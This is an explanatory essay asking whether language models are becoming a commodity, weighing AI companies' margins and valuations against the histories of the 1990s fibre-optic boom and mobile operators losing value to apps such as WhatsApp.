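# Will language models become a commodity? The telecoms comparison and where the profit in AI goes

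## What does it mean for language models to become a commodity?

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to write prose and code on request. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train frontier models, which are among the most capable available at the time. A commodity is a good, such as wheat or copper, whose buyers see its sellers as interchangeable and choose mainly on price. Since 2023, engineers, investors and analysts have argued over whether language models are becoming a commodity.

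Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) estimates that, under its main assumptions, about three quarters of each valuation comes from cash that arrives more than ten years from now, so the companies would have to stay profitable for a long time. Sceptics doubt that they can, and point to telecoms companies, which built networks the world depends on while other businesses earned most of the profit from what travelled over them.

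### Who gets paid for one request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding tool, in one sentence, to find out why a test fails and fix the fault. The tool gathers the relevant files, adds standing instructions and sends everything to a language model. The reply may call for another file or a trial run of the program. The tool does that step and sends back the result, and the loop repeats until the test passes. Model companies measure this text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A one-sentence request can use hundreds of thousands of them.

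The money passes through several layers of businesses, which together make up the AI stack. The programmer's employer pays the company behind the coding tool, often a fixed monthly price per user. That company is in the application layer, which builds products for end users on top of models. Unless it has trained its own model, it pays a company in the model layer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, by the token. The model company pays for the servers that run the model, and much of that money goes to the infrastructure layer, which includes the companies that build or rent out data centres and the chip companies that supply them. Nvidia designs most of the chips and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them.

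Some of these payments are much harder to stop than others. The programmer's employer can usually cancel a subscription, and the tool company can often send its next request to another model. The model company has less flexibility. Anthropic owes at least $518 billion for infrastructure over about a decade, according to a Reuters report that Peterson cites, and must pay roughly 80% of that regardless of customer demand.

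Many companies also work in several layers. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and sells applications. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding tools that compete with their own customers' tools. A company that trains models could therefore prosper even if the models earned little.

### Costs, margins and value capture

Training a model is a fixed cost, which does not grow with sales. Inference, or running the trained model to answer requests, has a marginal cost because each additional million tokens takes more server time. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If the tool company pays the model company $1 for the programmer's request and the servers cost 55 cents, the model company's gross margin is 45%.

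That invented figure is within the 40–50% range that the technology analyst Benedict Evans gave for inference in July 2026, based on press reports, in *Ways to think about token pricing*. Later figures for Anthropic are higher. In a December blog post, *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) reports analysts' estimates of 65% to 85%, based on the company's share prospectus. The estimates vary with how analysts treat payments to cloud partners and the cost of serving free users.

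A company with a healthy gross margin can still lose money, because the margin has to pay for training. With $9 billion a year in fixed costs, a company breaks even on $20 billion of revenue at a gross margin of 45%, but needs $90 billion at 10%. Commoditisation worries investors because, if buyers care only about price, rivals can undercut one another until the price barely covers the servers and little is left to pay for training.

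Value capture is the share of a technology's benefit that a company keeps as profit. Peterson, following 1986 work by the economist David Teece, notes that inventors often lose this share to whoever owns the other things needed to bring an invention to market, such as factories or a sales network. If a language model helps discover a successful drug, the model's developer might collect royalties on the drug or only the price of the tokens.

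### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls models a commodity may mean that buyers treat them as interchangeable, that their prices fall, or that the companies that train them will earn little. Each of these can be true without the others.

Falling prices are the easiest sign of commoditization to observe, but the weakest evidence about profit. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, the average price per token fell 83% between early January and mid-November 2026. Spending rose 7.6-fold over the same period because paid use rose 44-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Higher spending doesn't guarantee higher profit, but a seller's profit can grow if its costs fall faster than its prices.

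Buyers can still see differences between models when prices fall. In October 2026 developers on OpenRouter paid 6.2 times as much per token for closed models, whose makers keep the trained parameters private, as for open-weight models, which any company can download, run and sell access to. Nicolas calculates that closed models accounted for 72% of spending but only three in ten tokens. Buyers plainly do not regard the two groups as the same good, but this comparison cannot show whether they regard the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as interchangeable. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Two new Google models drew extra use on OpenRouter without obviously taking it from existing models, which suggests that developers pick different models for different jobs.

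Interchangeable goods can be both expensive and profitable. One tonne of copper is as good as another, yet the price still rises when demand exceeds supply. A similar shortage may be keeping model prices up now. *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2026), a set of slides from May, says that the shortage of computing capacity lets model companies charge according to what the buyer gains from the work. Even identical models could earn good margins for as long as such a shortage lasted.

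A company can also lose money on a product that nobody else can match. Peterson reports that Anthropic's operating losses in 2025 exceeded $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. A company can lose that much without a price war if it spends more on building its next model and finding customers than it earns from the models it already sells.

### From the Google memo to Evans

The commodity argument reached a wide public in May 2023, when the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked internal Google document in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Patel and Ahmad stressed that they disagreed with the document and that it was one employee's opinion. Fortune (2023) named the employee as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. "Moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's word for a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors.

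Sernau based his case on what volunteers had done with Meta's LLaMA model. It had leaked that March, and within weeks they were adapting it cheaply by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of retraining the whole model. Sernau wrote that they were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He argued that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good.

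Part of this has held up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. In the September ranking that Mozilla used, closed models held the top four places and open models the next four. But customers kept paying, and cheap adaptation by amateurs did not replace large-scale training. Meta's October 2026 open model has 816 billion parameters (Patience, 2026, *Patience on AI*), more than sixty times as many as the models Sernau admired.

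By early 2025, investors were comparing AI companies to airlines, which have high costs, thin margins and nearly identical products. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz recalled that debate in October 2026, after OpenAI had cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80%. *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) took the cut as a sign that models had become a commodity. The cut is good evidence that companies compete on price, but weaker evidence that buyers see no difference in quality.

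Evans makes the strongest current version of the argument, and it doesn't depend on volunteers or free models. The leading companies use mostly the same science and training data and get mostly the same results. Nobody has yet found a network effect like that of Microsoft Windows, where each new user makes the product more valuable to the others. Newcomers can still catch up, and in the first half of 2026 Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies returned to the leaderboards. High prices reflect a shortage of capacity, and a trillion dollars or more of data-centre spending is coming to relieve it. Evans expects frontier models to move towards being low-margin infrastructure as the shortage eases, and says the outcome depends on four questions.

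1. How many uses will pay for the frontier? Some jobs already run well on a small, old or free model. Others improve with the most expensive one, but the improvement has to be worth the price to the buyer.
2. Will the frontier keep moving? If new models stop getting much better, or stop needing more computing power to do so, cheaper models catch up and the premium for being ahead disappears.
3. Will competition at the frontier stay fierce? Rising costs could drive companies out, or models could diverge until each has a clear lead in some field. Either would give the remaining sellers more power over price.
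4. How much of the value in the most demanding uses goes to the model itself? A model that does the whole job could earn a share of the result. A model that needs other companies' software, private data and sales staff around it is one supplier among several.

Evans treats all four as matters of degree. At one extreme, "two or three giant minds" run half of everything and set their own terms. At the other, models are like databases, which are part of almost every business application, while the profit goes to the companies that sell the applications. Evans concludes that every route to lasting pricing power "requires something to change". The number of competitors might shrink, network effects might appear, chatbots might grow into full products, or one company might outperform the rest. Governments might also restrict open models.

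Evans compares language models to fibre-optic cable, mobile data, chip manufacturing and cloud computing. He finds mobile data the most useful comparison because operators carried enormously more traffic while their share prices stayed flat. But he warns that analogies have no predictive value. He recalls that around 2010 many clever people expected Google's Android to beat Apple's iPhone software because the "open" Windows PC had beaten the "closed" Mac. In his view, past cases show only that an important, expensive and technically brilliant industry can end up with high margins or low ones.

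That warning applies to the telecoms comparison as much as to any other, so Evans's forecast depends on his claims about rivals, network effects and supply. The claim about supply is the weakest, because low margins also require the shortage to end, and Evans himself says nobody knows how much computing the next popular uses will need. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) supports a narrower conclusion, that competitive pressure falls mainly on the model layer. A company that depends on that layer may lose margin before it has built other strengths, such as distribution or close ties with customers.

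Nicolas sets out the main opposing position, which is that the critics' argument holds for individual models but not for the companies that make them. In this view, any one model loses its lead within months, but by then its maker has released a better one, and buyers keep paying extra for whichever model is ahead.

### OpenRouter as a source of evidence

Much of the public evidence on prices and switching comes from the marketplace OpenRouter, because model companies rarely publish comparable figures. OpenRouter advertises more than 500 models from over 80 providers through a single connection. A developer can switch models by editing one string of text in a program, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). The developer pays the model company's posted price plus a fee, which Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*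 puts at about 5%. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe was close to buying OpenRouter for more than $7 billion, according to *Stripe reportedly finalizes deal to buy AI model router OpenRouter* (Riley, 2026).

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter carried roughly 2% of the tokens that language models processed worldwide in May 2026. It compares OpenRouter's 100 trillion tokens that month with a world total of 5 to 7 quadrillion, based on Google's disclosure of 3.2 quadrillion. The share may have risen since. OpenRouter handled 790 trillion tokens in October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026), though use elsewhere was also growing.

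OpenRouter's mix of customers is a more serious limitation than its size. Borri and colleagues found that seven in ten accounts use models from at least two providers. Programming makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter sorts by purpose. The data leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts and the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT directly. Zhang and colleagues describe the remaining buyers as the most sensitive to price and capability, and expect large companies that have tested a model inside their own systems to switch more slowly. In consumer products, old models may lose traffic at least as fast as on OpenRouter, because the maker usually moves everyone to the new model on the day of release. But those users stay with the same supplier, so OpenRouter's figures probably overstate how readily the average customer leaves a model company.

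## What happened to the companies that laid fibre in the 1990s?

People who compare AI companies to telecoms companies are often thinking of the businesses that laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. The cable carries data as pulses of light through strands of glass. Many of these companies failed even though internet traffic in the United States roughly doubled every year from 1997. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997 and the start of the bust to 2000. The industry had more than 60 bankruptcies by 2002, according to the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

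### A new law and a rush to dig

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to competition. The regional companies that owned the local lines, known as the Baby Bells, had to lease parts of their networks to newcomers at prices close to cost. Over the next five years, telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion in fibre, switches and wireless networks, according to Litan's *The Telecommunications Crash* (2002).

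Companies that had barely existed before laid much of the long-distance fibre. In 1996 AT&T, MCI, Sprint and WorldCom accounted for nearly three quarters of the fibre that American long-distance carriers had laid. By 1999 their share was 30%, while new national carriers and utilities held 45%, according to Lightwave's *Year 2000 fiber deployment in North America*.

Each newcomer had good reason to lay far more fibre than it needed. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) explains that most of the money goes on rights of way and digging, while the glass is cheap. A company that had already opened a trench could avoid digging again by laying a cable with up to 432 strands and leaving empty conduits beside it. But its rivals were doing the same, often in the same street. Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, quotes a consultant who found a trench on every major street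 in Washington, D.C., as one company after another laid fibre next to a rival's new fibre. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

Some of the early demand for fibre came from the companies building the networks. Lightwave reports that between January 1998 and June 1999 US carriers supplied more than 64,000 miles of unused fibre routes under long-term rights of use, which helped to pay for construction. Many of the buyers were other carriers that wanted to extend their own networks. By early 2001 these sales had almost stopped, according to Lightwave's *Dark fiber market moves into metropolitan networking* (2002). The carriers were each other's customers as well as competitors, so when investors stopped funding them, demand fell but supply did not.

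### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Investors and executives justified the building by claiming that internet traffic was doubling roughly every 100 days. A 2002 industry study, cited by Laser Focus World, traces the claim to a February 1997 WorldCom press release and an April 1998 US Department of Commerce report. Odlyzko (2010) points out in *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, that the Commerce report credited the estimate to WorldCom's subsidiary UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers.

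The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days had once been true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, as the World Wide Web spread, then returned to its early-1990s growth rate of roughly 100% a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, and a colleague established this from the partial statistics that carriers and research networks released. Odlyzko uses "doubling" loosely, for anything between 70% and 150% a year. Even so, the two rates are far apart. Over four years, traffic that doubles annually grows 16-fold, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold.

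Public data was enough to show that the faster rate was impossible. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko starts from the 15 terabytes a month that the main US network carried at the end of 1994, when the government still funded and measured it. If traffic had doubled every three months from then until the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold. Even with 500 million users, a generous estimate, each would have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were typically online for less than an hour a day.

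Extra capacity did not create its own traffic either, at least not quickly. Odlyzko cites the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States. Its operators tripled the capacity of the badly congested line in December 1998, but traffic rose above its usual growth trend only briefly. From 1996 to early 2001, traffic grew 88% a year and capacity grew 165%.

People in the industry still repeated the claim. James Crowe, the head of the new carrier Level 3, told financial analysts in late 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He offered this as proof that the supply of fibre in the United States could not meet demand.

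But bad forecasts don't explain every failure. Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic and then around the world, had based its business plan on traffic doubling about once a year, which was correct. Odlyzko learned this when lawyers consulted him after the crash, and he described it in 2023 on the mailing list of NANOG, a group for network operators. The company's mistake was to assume that its rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. They got all three, partly because they and their backers believed the 100-day story and thought there was room for everyone. Global Crossing's expansion into networks on land added to its troubles. Its case is the more worrying one for an investor, because it shows that a company can be right about demand and still lose its money to competitors.

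### Why a bankrupt network keeps selling

While companies were laying more strands, equipment makers were raising the capacity of each one. Their systems sent many colours of light down a strand at once, each a separate channel. By 2003 a single strand could carry 80 channels, each at 10 billion bits per second. Their combined capacity was more than twice the average traffic on the whole US internet in late 2002, according to an estimate by Odlyzko reported in Laser Focus World. One strand could not have carried all that traffic in practice, because it was going to different places. But a carrier with a half-empty cable could now add capacity for the price of some electronics, often one channel at a time, without digging.

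A carrier pays to build its network before the first customer arrives, and it cannot recover that fixed cost by closing. Suppose a carrier borrows $1 billion at 10% interest to build a network that costs $50 million a year to run. It needs $150 million a year from customers to cover its running costs and interest. If a price war cuts its revenue to $80 million, it loses money, but it still has $30 million for its lenders after running costs, and it would have nothing for them if it closed. The carrier will therefore keep selling as long as its revenue more than covers its running costs, and its rivals will do the same.

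The company can't pay $100 million of interest with $30 million, so it eventually defaults. Its lenders sell the network for whatever they can get, say $200 million. At the same 10%, the new owner needs $20 million a year to cover the purchase and $50 million to run the network, so the $80 million of revenue that was too little for the first owner now leaves a profit of $10 million. A rival that still carries its original debt has to compete with a company that has the same kind of network but can cover its costs with half the revenue.

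At a July 2002 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2006), Senator Sam Brownback warned that small telephone companies would have to compete with a WorldCom that bankruptcy had made "leaner and meaner", while it still owed them money. The law also helped keep bankrupt carriers' capacity in use. Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), said that a bankrupt carrier had to give public notice before it cut off customers and that the FCC could make it wait longer. He said almost no customers had lost service in the 23 bankruptcies of fixed-line and similar carriers since November 2001.

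As this reasoning predicts, rents on long-distance routes dropped by an average of 70% in two years, according to a study by the research firm TeleGeography, reported in Light Reading. The fall was steeper because customers expected prices to keep dropping. John Legere, Global Crossing's chief executive, told the Senate that from the middle of 2001 customers could see the oversupply and put off buying in the hope of a better deal.

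The "last mile", the local line into a home or office, escaped the price war. Few newcomers had managed to build one, and the Baby Bells still controlled about 95% of local telephone lines in 2002. Legere complained that sending a signal from London to New York cost Global Crossing a fraction of what it paid the local telephone company to carry it on to a customer in Manhattan. The established local companies also lost less of their stock market value. By Powell's figures, they were down nearly 40% so far that year, while long-distance companies were down 68%.

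### Lucent, Nortel and the loans to customers

Part of the borrowed money came from the companies that made the equipment. In this arrangement, called vendor financing, a manufacturer lends a customer the money to buy its products. The manufacturer reports the sale as revenue straight away, but it may never collect the money if the customer fails.

Lucent, the former equipment arm of AT&T, committed the most to such loans. Its total was $8.1 billion, compared with $3.1 billion at Nortel of Canada and $2.4 billion at Cisco, according to figures collected by the investor Tunguz. Treasury & Risk (2002) reports that Wall Street wanted revenue to grow by at least 10% a year, so Lucent's sales staff offered weak customers enough credit to close the deal and ignored warnings that these customers might not repay. In the last three months of 2000 alone, the company used up $2.2 billion in cash.

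Investors had trouble seeing the risk. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* found that manufacturers reported the loans in many ways, sometimes as current revenue and sometimes as future revenue. Then customers began to default. Winstar, which connected offices by radio instead of cable, missed about $75 million of interest payments in April 2001 and filed for bankruptcy. It also sued Lucent for $10 billion, alleging that Lucent had broken a five-year supply agreement (Gregson, 2001, *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*). Several manufacturers took large losses on their loans that year, according to Euromoney's *Vendor finance*.

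These loans were small relative to the industry's spending. The three companies' commitments add up to $13.6 billion, less than 3% of what Litan says the industry spent. Commitments also overstate what the companies could lose, since Nortel had only $1.4 billion of its $3.1 billion outstanding. The loans did damage because they made demand look stronger than it was and tied the manufacturers to their weakest customers. CNN Money (2001) reported that unsold equipment piled up at Cisco and Nortel as well when carriers of every kind cut their budgets. Nortel had made up more than 35% of the value of Toronto's main share index at its height in 2000, and employed about 94,000 people. It filed for bankruptcy in 2009, which The Canadian Encyclopedia calls the largest corporate failure in the country's history.

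### How much did they build, and how much of it did anyone use?

Published figures for the boom differ so widely that some of them look like mistakes. Most are measurements of different things.

The largest total in circulation, $2 trillion, has been used for two different things. At the 2002 Senate hearing, Senator John McCain quoted a newspaper report of more than $2 trillion of "investment", while Powell used the number for the fall in telecoms companies' market value. Powell's use is better supported, since Litan also puts shareholders' losses at roughly $2 trillion. The investment figure may have come from adding up the industry's borrowing. Legere cited a Wall Street Journal report that the industry had borrowed more than $1.5 trillion from banks since 1996 and raised another $600 billion or more from bonds. But such a total can count the same debt twice when a company refinances, and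 can include money borrowed for takeovers.

Litan's $500 billion is the most useful figure for money actually spent on networks in the United States, though it covers much more than fibre. Odlyzko estimated the waste at $150 billion in America and $50 billion elsewhere, in remarks to The Economist quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003). The two American figures suggest that about three dollars in ten went on networks nobody needed at the time.

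Distances cause similar confusion because some figures count route miles and others count strand miles. A route mile is a mile of trench or duct, and it can hold hundreds of miles of individual strands. The Christian Science Monitor's *Laying down the line* reported that 78 million miles of "cable" were in place by early 2001, enough to circle the Earth about 3,000 times. That number, from the research firm KMI, only makes sense as a count of strand miles. The carrier Metromedia had 380,000 strand miles on 1,000 route miles, according to Channel Futures' *Fiber Buildout Boom Continues*. Level 3's whole network between US cities was 16,000 route miles long.

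Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, shows how journalists and investors confused different measures of unused fibre. A strand is "dark" until a carrier attaches equipment to it, and "lit" afterwards. A lit strand can still have most of its channels empty, and even a working channel carries much less than its maximum on average, because carriers build for the busiest moments. The investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated in March 2001 that average traffic was about 3% of working capacity. Others took this to mean that 97% of the fibre lay idle. Washington Monthly, for example, cited a Merrill Lynch figure of 2.6% as the share of new cable in use. The "2.7% used" that people still quote is probably related to these figures.

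Newspapers reported a separate estimate that 95% of fibre was dark, or unused, as in The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). Research firms that counted strands found a larger share in use, as did a study of 22 intercity routes reported in Channel Futures (2001).

| What the estimate measures | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Strands lit, all US carriers, 2001 | 35% | Hardy, from Merrill Lynch |
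| Strands lit, 22 major intercity routes, 2001 | 22% | Channel Futures, from TeleChoice |
| Strands lit, 2003 | 10% | Laser Focus World, from TeleGeography |
| Channels lit on those lit strands, 2003 | 10% | Laser Focus World, from TeleGeography |
| Average traffic as a share of working capacity, 2002 | 10.7% | Hardy, from Merrill Lynch |

Between 65% and 90% of fibre strands were dark, depending on whose networks the researchers counted. TeleGeography's two figures together imply that carriers were using about 1% of what the fibre could have carried if every strand and channel had been lit, which is close to Litan's "no more than two percent".

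The last row of the table looks much better than the others. Merrill Lynch put normal average use at 15%, so the working part of the network was only about 30% less busy than usual. Fibre makers emphasised this. OFS, formerly part of Lucent, argued in 2002 that there was no glut and that carriers would run short of capacity by the winter. Yet rents were collapsing. The most likely explanation is that dark fibre held prices down even though it carried no traffic, because everyone knew its owners could light it cheaply if prices recovered.

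### Who ended up with the networks

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002 with a working worldwide network of 101,000 route miles and more than $8 billion of debt. Its chief executive, John Legere, cut the staff from nearly 14,000 to 5,000, and the company kept nearly all its customers. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a state-backed investor, then bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million, a small fraction of what the network's builders had borrowed. Global Crossing left bankruptcy in December 2003.

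WorldCom followed, filing for bankruptcy on 21 July 2002. The Associated Press called it the biggest corporate bankruptcy in history. WorldCom's managers had inflated profits by booking everyday expenses as long-term investments, a fraud first put at $3.8 billion. But the business was failing before the fraud became public. Powell pointed out that WorldCom's shares were trading at around $1 the day before the news broke, down from the $60s. The company came out of bankruptcy in 2004 under the name MCI, and Verizon bought it in 2006.

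Level 3 avoided bankruptcy. It bought Global Crossing in 2011, and the telephone company CenturyLink, now called Lumen, bought Level 3 in 2017. So all three networks passed to companies that also owned local telephone lines.

The crash immediately gave customers cheaper calls and data. There is little evidence for the popular claim that the leftover fibre also made online video and cloud computing possible a few years later, though it is plausible, since both need to move large amounts of data cheaply over long distances. On the NANOG list in 2023, Odlyzko was still asking network engineers for solid information about what became of the fibre, even from one large carrier. His impression from talking to people in the industry was that much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried any traffic, because better fibre came on the market first. In at least some cases, carriers did reuse the empty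 conduit. They had commonly laid four pipes and filled only one, so they could later blow new fibre through the other three without digging up the road.

Later construction fits that account. Communications of the ACM reports that carriers laid comparatively little fibre for most of the decade after the crash, then installed about 19 million miles of it in the United States in 2011, the most since 2000. Much of the old fibre was still dark at the time. If video and cloud companies did get a bargain from the boom, a good part of it may have been the underground ducts.

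## Why did mobile operators carry the growth in data without keeping the profit?

The companies that laid fibre in the 1990s built far ahead of demand. Mobile operators had the opposite problem around 2010, when smartphones filled their networks faster than they could add capacity. Customers paid for the service and billions of people came to depend on it, yet operators as a group were poor investments.

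Evans prefers the comparison with mobile to the one with fibre partly because demand for computing exceeds supply today, as demand for mobile data did. The costs are also more alike. A mobile operator with a full network has to buy more equipment, much as a model company has to buy or rent more chips, whereas a fibre company with a finished trench does not.

### Traffic, revenue and share prices

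By 2021 mobile networks carried almost 300 times as much data as in 2011, according to the equipment maker Ericsson (2021). Monthly traffic, including home broadband delivered over mobile networks, rose from just over 30 exabytes (30 billion gigabytes) in mid-2019 (Ericsson, *Continued strong growth of mobile network data traffic in Q2 2026*) to 229 exabytes by the third quarter of 2026 (Telecompaper, *Global mobile data traffic up 22% in Q3*).

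Revenue has grown far more slowly than data traffic. Evans puts it at about a trillion dollars a year, with capital spending of $200 billion, and the industry's own figures are close to that. *The Mobile Economy 2026* (2026), a report from the operators' trade association, GSMA, gives revenue of $1.19 trillion in 2025 and forecasts $1.36 trillion in 2030, growth of less than 3% a year. GSMA Intelligence, the association's research arm, forecasts in *2026 Research Themes* (2025) that capital spending will be $179 billion in 2026, or 15% of revenue. Its *Global Mobile Trends 2026* (2026) reports that capital spending has stayed high for a decade while revenue per user has steadily declined.

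Index data largely supports Evans's point about flat share prices. A world index of telecoms shares from MSCI (2025) returned 2.6% a year over the ten years to April 2025, compared with 8.6% for world shares in general. Those returns include dividends, and telecoms shares were yielding 3.9% a year at the end of the period, so their prices probably stayed flat or fell slightly. The index is an imperfect measure of mobile because it includes companies that also own fixed lines. European communication services shares, a broader group than operators, did worse, returning 0.65% a year over ten years (MSCI, 2025).

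### Several networks selling the same connection

A phone opens the same apps on any network with a good signal. Operators differ in coverage, and some customers pay extra for it, but in a city with several good networks, customers have little to compare except price. When one operator builds a faster network, the others have to spend money to match it or lose customers, and once they all have one, none has an advantage to charge for.

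Flat-rate plans then stopped revenue from rising with use. A customer with a large or unlimited allowance takes up more capacity with each extra gigabyte but pays no more. Operators offered these plans anyway to win customers. Ericsson traces three jumps in world traffic to such offers. In 2015 a large American operator stopped counting some popular video services towards customers' allowances, and its competitors soon did the same. In 2017 a newcomer in India attracted huge numbers of smartphone users with cheap 4G. In 2018 fierce competition in China helped push growth in world traffic to around 90% a year.

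Traffic grew partly because data became cheap. The average smartphone used 1.9 gigabytes a month in 2016 and 22 gigabytes at the end of 2025, according to Ericsson's *Mobile traffic growth outlook*. Since revenue per user fell over that period, the price of a gigabyte must have dropped by roughly 90% or more. About three quarters of the traffic is video, and people would have watched much less of it at the old prices. Operators therefore missed far less profit than the growth in traffic suggests.

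Rules that took effect in the United States and the European Union in 2003 also removed a large obstacle to switching by letting customers keep their phone number when they changed operator. This "number portability" didn't force prices down by itself. American operators doubled the price of a text message between 2006 and 2008.

Governments also took a share. An operator needs a licence to use spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry its signals, and governments usually sell licences by auction. Bidders will pay up to what they expect to earn from a licence, so an auction can give the government much of the profit before the operator earns anything from it. GSMA Intelligence puts spectrum costs at 7% of operators' revenue, up 63% in ten years. The GSMA campaigns for cheaper spectrum, so it has an interest in highlighting this cost. Even on its figures, operators spend about twice as much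 on building and equipping their networks.

### How WhatsApp took over the text message

In June 2009 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the price of text messages. In testimony titled *The cost of text messaging*, the computer scientist Keshav (2009) calculated the most a text could cost an operator. A text is about 1,100 bits long, and a voice channel carries 8,000 bits a second. Even at 20% of its capacity, and after allowing for lost messages, one channel could carry 81 texts a minute. Operators sold a minute of voice for about 7 cents, so the radio link for one text could cost them no more than about 0.09 cents. Keshav roughly tripled this to cover billing, to get 0.3 cents. Operators charged 15 to 20 cents for a text outside a monthly plan, a margin of at least 98%.

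The four largest American operators had also raised the price of a text message from 10 cents to 15 and then to 20, each time within weeks or months of one another, according to Kohl (2009), the senator who chaired the subcommittee. Together they held more than 90% of the market (*Senate Hearing 111-496*). One operator's text is as good as another's, yet texts were enormously profitable because there were few sellers and none of them undercut the others.

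Competition from companies that owned no network ended this. WhatsApp sends messages over a phone's data connection, which the customer has already paid for. The Dutch operator KPN was affected early. In August 2010, almost nobody on its youth brand, Hi, used WhatsApp. By April 2011, 85% did, according to the Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers. KPN showed its shareholders how one customer's monthly use and bill had changed in a year, after the customer switched from an older Nokia to an Android phone.

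| | Older Nokia | Android phone |
|---|---|---|
| Voice minutes | 200 | 175 |
| Text messages | 200 | 160 |
| Data (megabytes) | 37 | 200 |
| Total bill | €62.45 | €48.95 |

The customer was using more than five times as much data and paying 22% less.

KPN planned to charge extra for some of the apps that were replacing its own services. It could detect which app a customer was using by inspecting traffic. "We will not block new services or applications; we will monetize them," its spokesman Marco Visser told shareholders. The plan caused an outcry. On 8 June 2011 the Dutch minister of economic affairs accepted an amendment that guaranteed net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not interfere with what their customers do online (van 't Klooster, 2011, *The Netherlands take Pole Position in the Regulation of Net Neutrality*). Operators could no longer charge different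 rates for different apps.

KPN instead raised all its mobile internet prices, according to Shine's *Biggest Dutch telco raises prices*. The other two Dutch operators also raised theirs, which left the country with some of the most expensive mobile data in Europe, according to *Net Neutrality Law has been blamed for rises in mobile data prices* (2011). The law therefore stopped operators from taking a share of what each app was worth to the customer, but still let them charge more for the connection.

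The average number of texts per KPN user fell from 49 in the third quarter of 2010 to 32 a year later, and mobile service revenue fell 11%, according to Telecompetitor's *Text messaging about to encounter over the top competition*. KPN blamed WhatsApp and similar apps for only about 2 percentage points of an 8.1% fall in Dutch service revenue in early 2011, according to *KPN says IP based messaging cannibalised SMS traffic in Q1*.

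KPN's own pricing had made matters worse. Its Dutch plans included fewer texts and minutes than those of its German and Belgian brands, giving Dutch customers a reason to look elsewhere, according to CCS Insight's *Networks Battle Internet Messaging Rivals*. Non-messaging data replaced some of the income Dutch operators lost, and by mid-2011 it earned them more than messaging did, according to GSMA Intelligence's *SMS on the decline as third party messaging gains traction*.

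Most of the money that operators lost to WhatsApp stayed with its users, because the app charged them little or nothing. Facebook bought WhatsApp for about $19 billion in 2014, which made the founders very rich but was small compared with the operators' yearly revenue. Much of the value in messaging went to customers, although Evans writes that "all the value" of mobile data went to others further up the stack.

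### Phone makers, app stores and i-mode

Before smartphones, operators chose which phones to sell and loaded them with their own menus ("decks"), from which customers bought ringtones, games and news. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007 and its App Store in 2008, and kept 30% of what customers paid for apps. Google opened a similar store for Android phones. Apple or Google now held a customer's apps, purchases and payment details, and the customer kept them when changing operator. GSMA Intelligence reports that 81% of smartphone users intend to buy the same brand for their next phone. Apple's profit in 2025 was more than $106 billion, according to Evans.

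Operators tried repeatedly to sell something more valuable than a connection. Evans lists several of their efforts among the forgotten ideas of the early mobile internet, including WAP, a format for cut-down web pages; DVB-H, which broadcast television to phones; and Joyn, a joint messaging service launched after WhatsApp had already taken hold. Each had its own faults, but an operator could also sell content only to its own customers, while WhatsApp worked for anyone with a smartphone, on any network and in any country. Joyn's backers hoped to get round this by working together, which meant persuading many competitors to adopt the same service.

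The Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo did much better with i-mode, which it launched in February 1999. Customers pressed a button on the phone to reach a menu of approved sites for news, banking, games and ringtones. DoCoMo added the sites' subscription fees to the phone bill, kept 9% and passed on the rest, which gave companies good reason to build sites. It also charged customers for the data they used, so popular sites increased its data revenue. Within five years, i-mode had more than 40 million subscribers.

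DoCoMo could do this because it told manufacturers what phones to make and controlled the network, the menu and the billing. Operators abroad that licensed i-mode, including KPN in 2002, had much less influence over phone makers, and the service never became important in their markets. Even in Japan the advantage lasted only until smartphones arrived. DoCoMo began selling the iPhone in 2013, and in 2019 it announced that i-mode would close in March 2026.

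### Operators that still earn good margins

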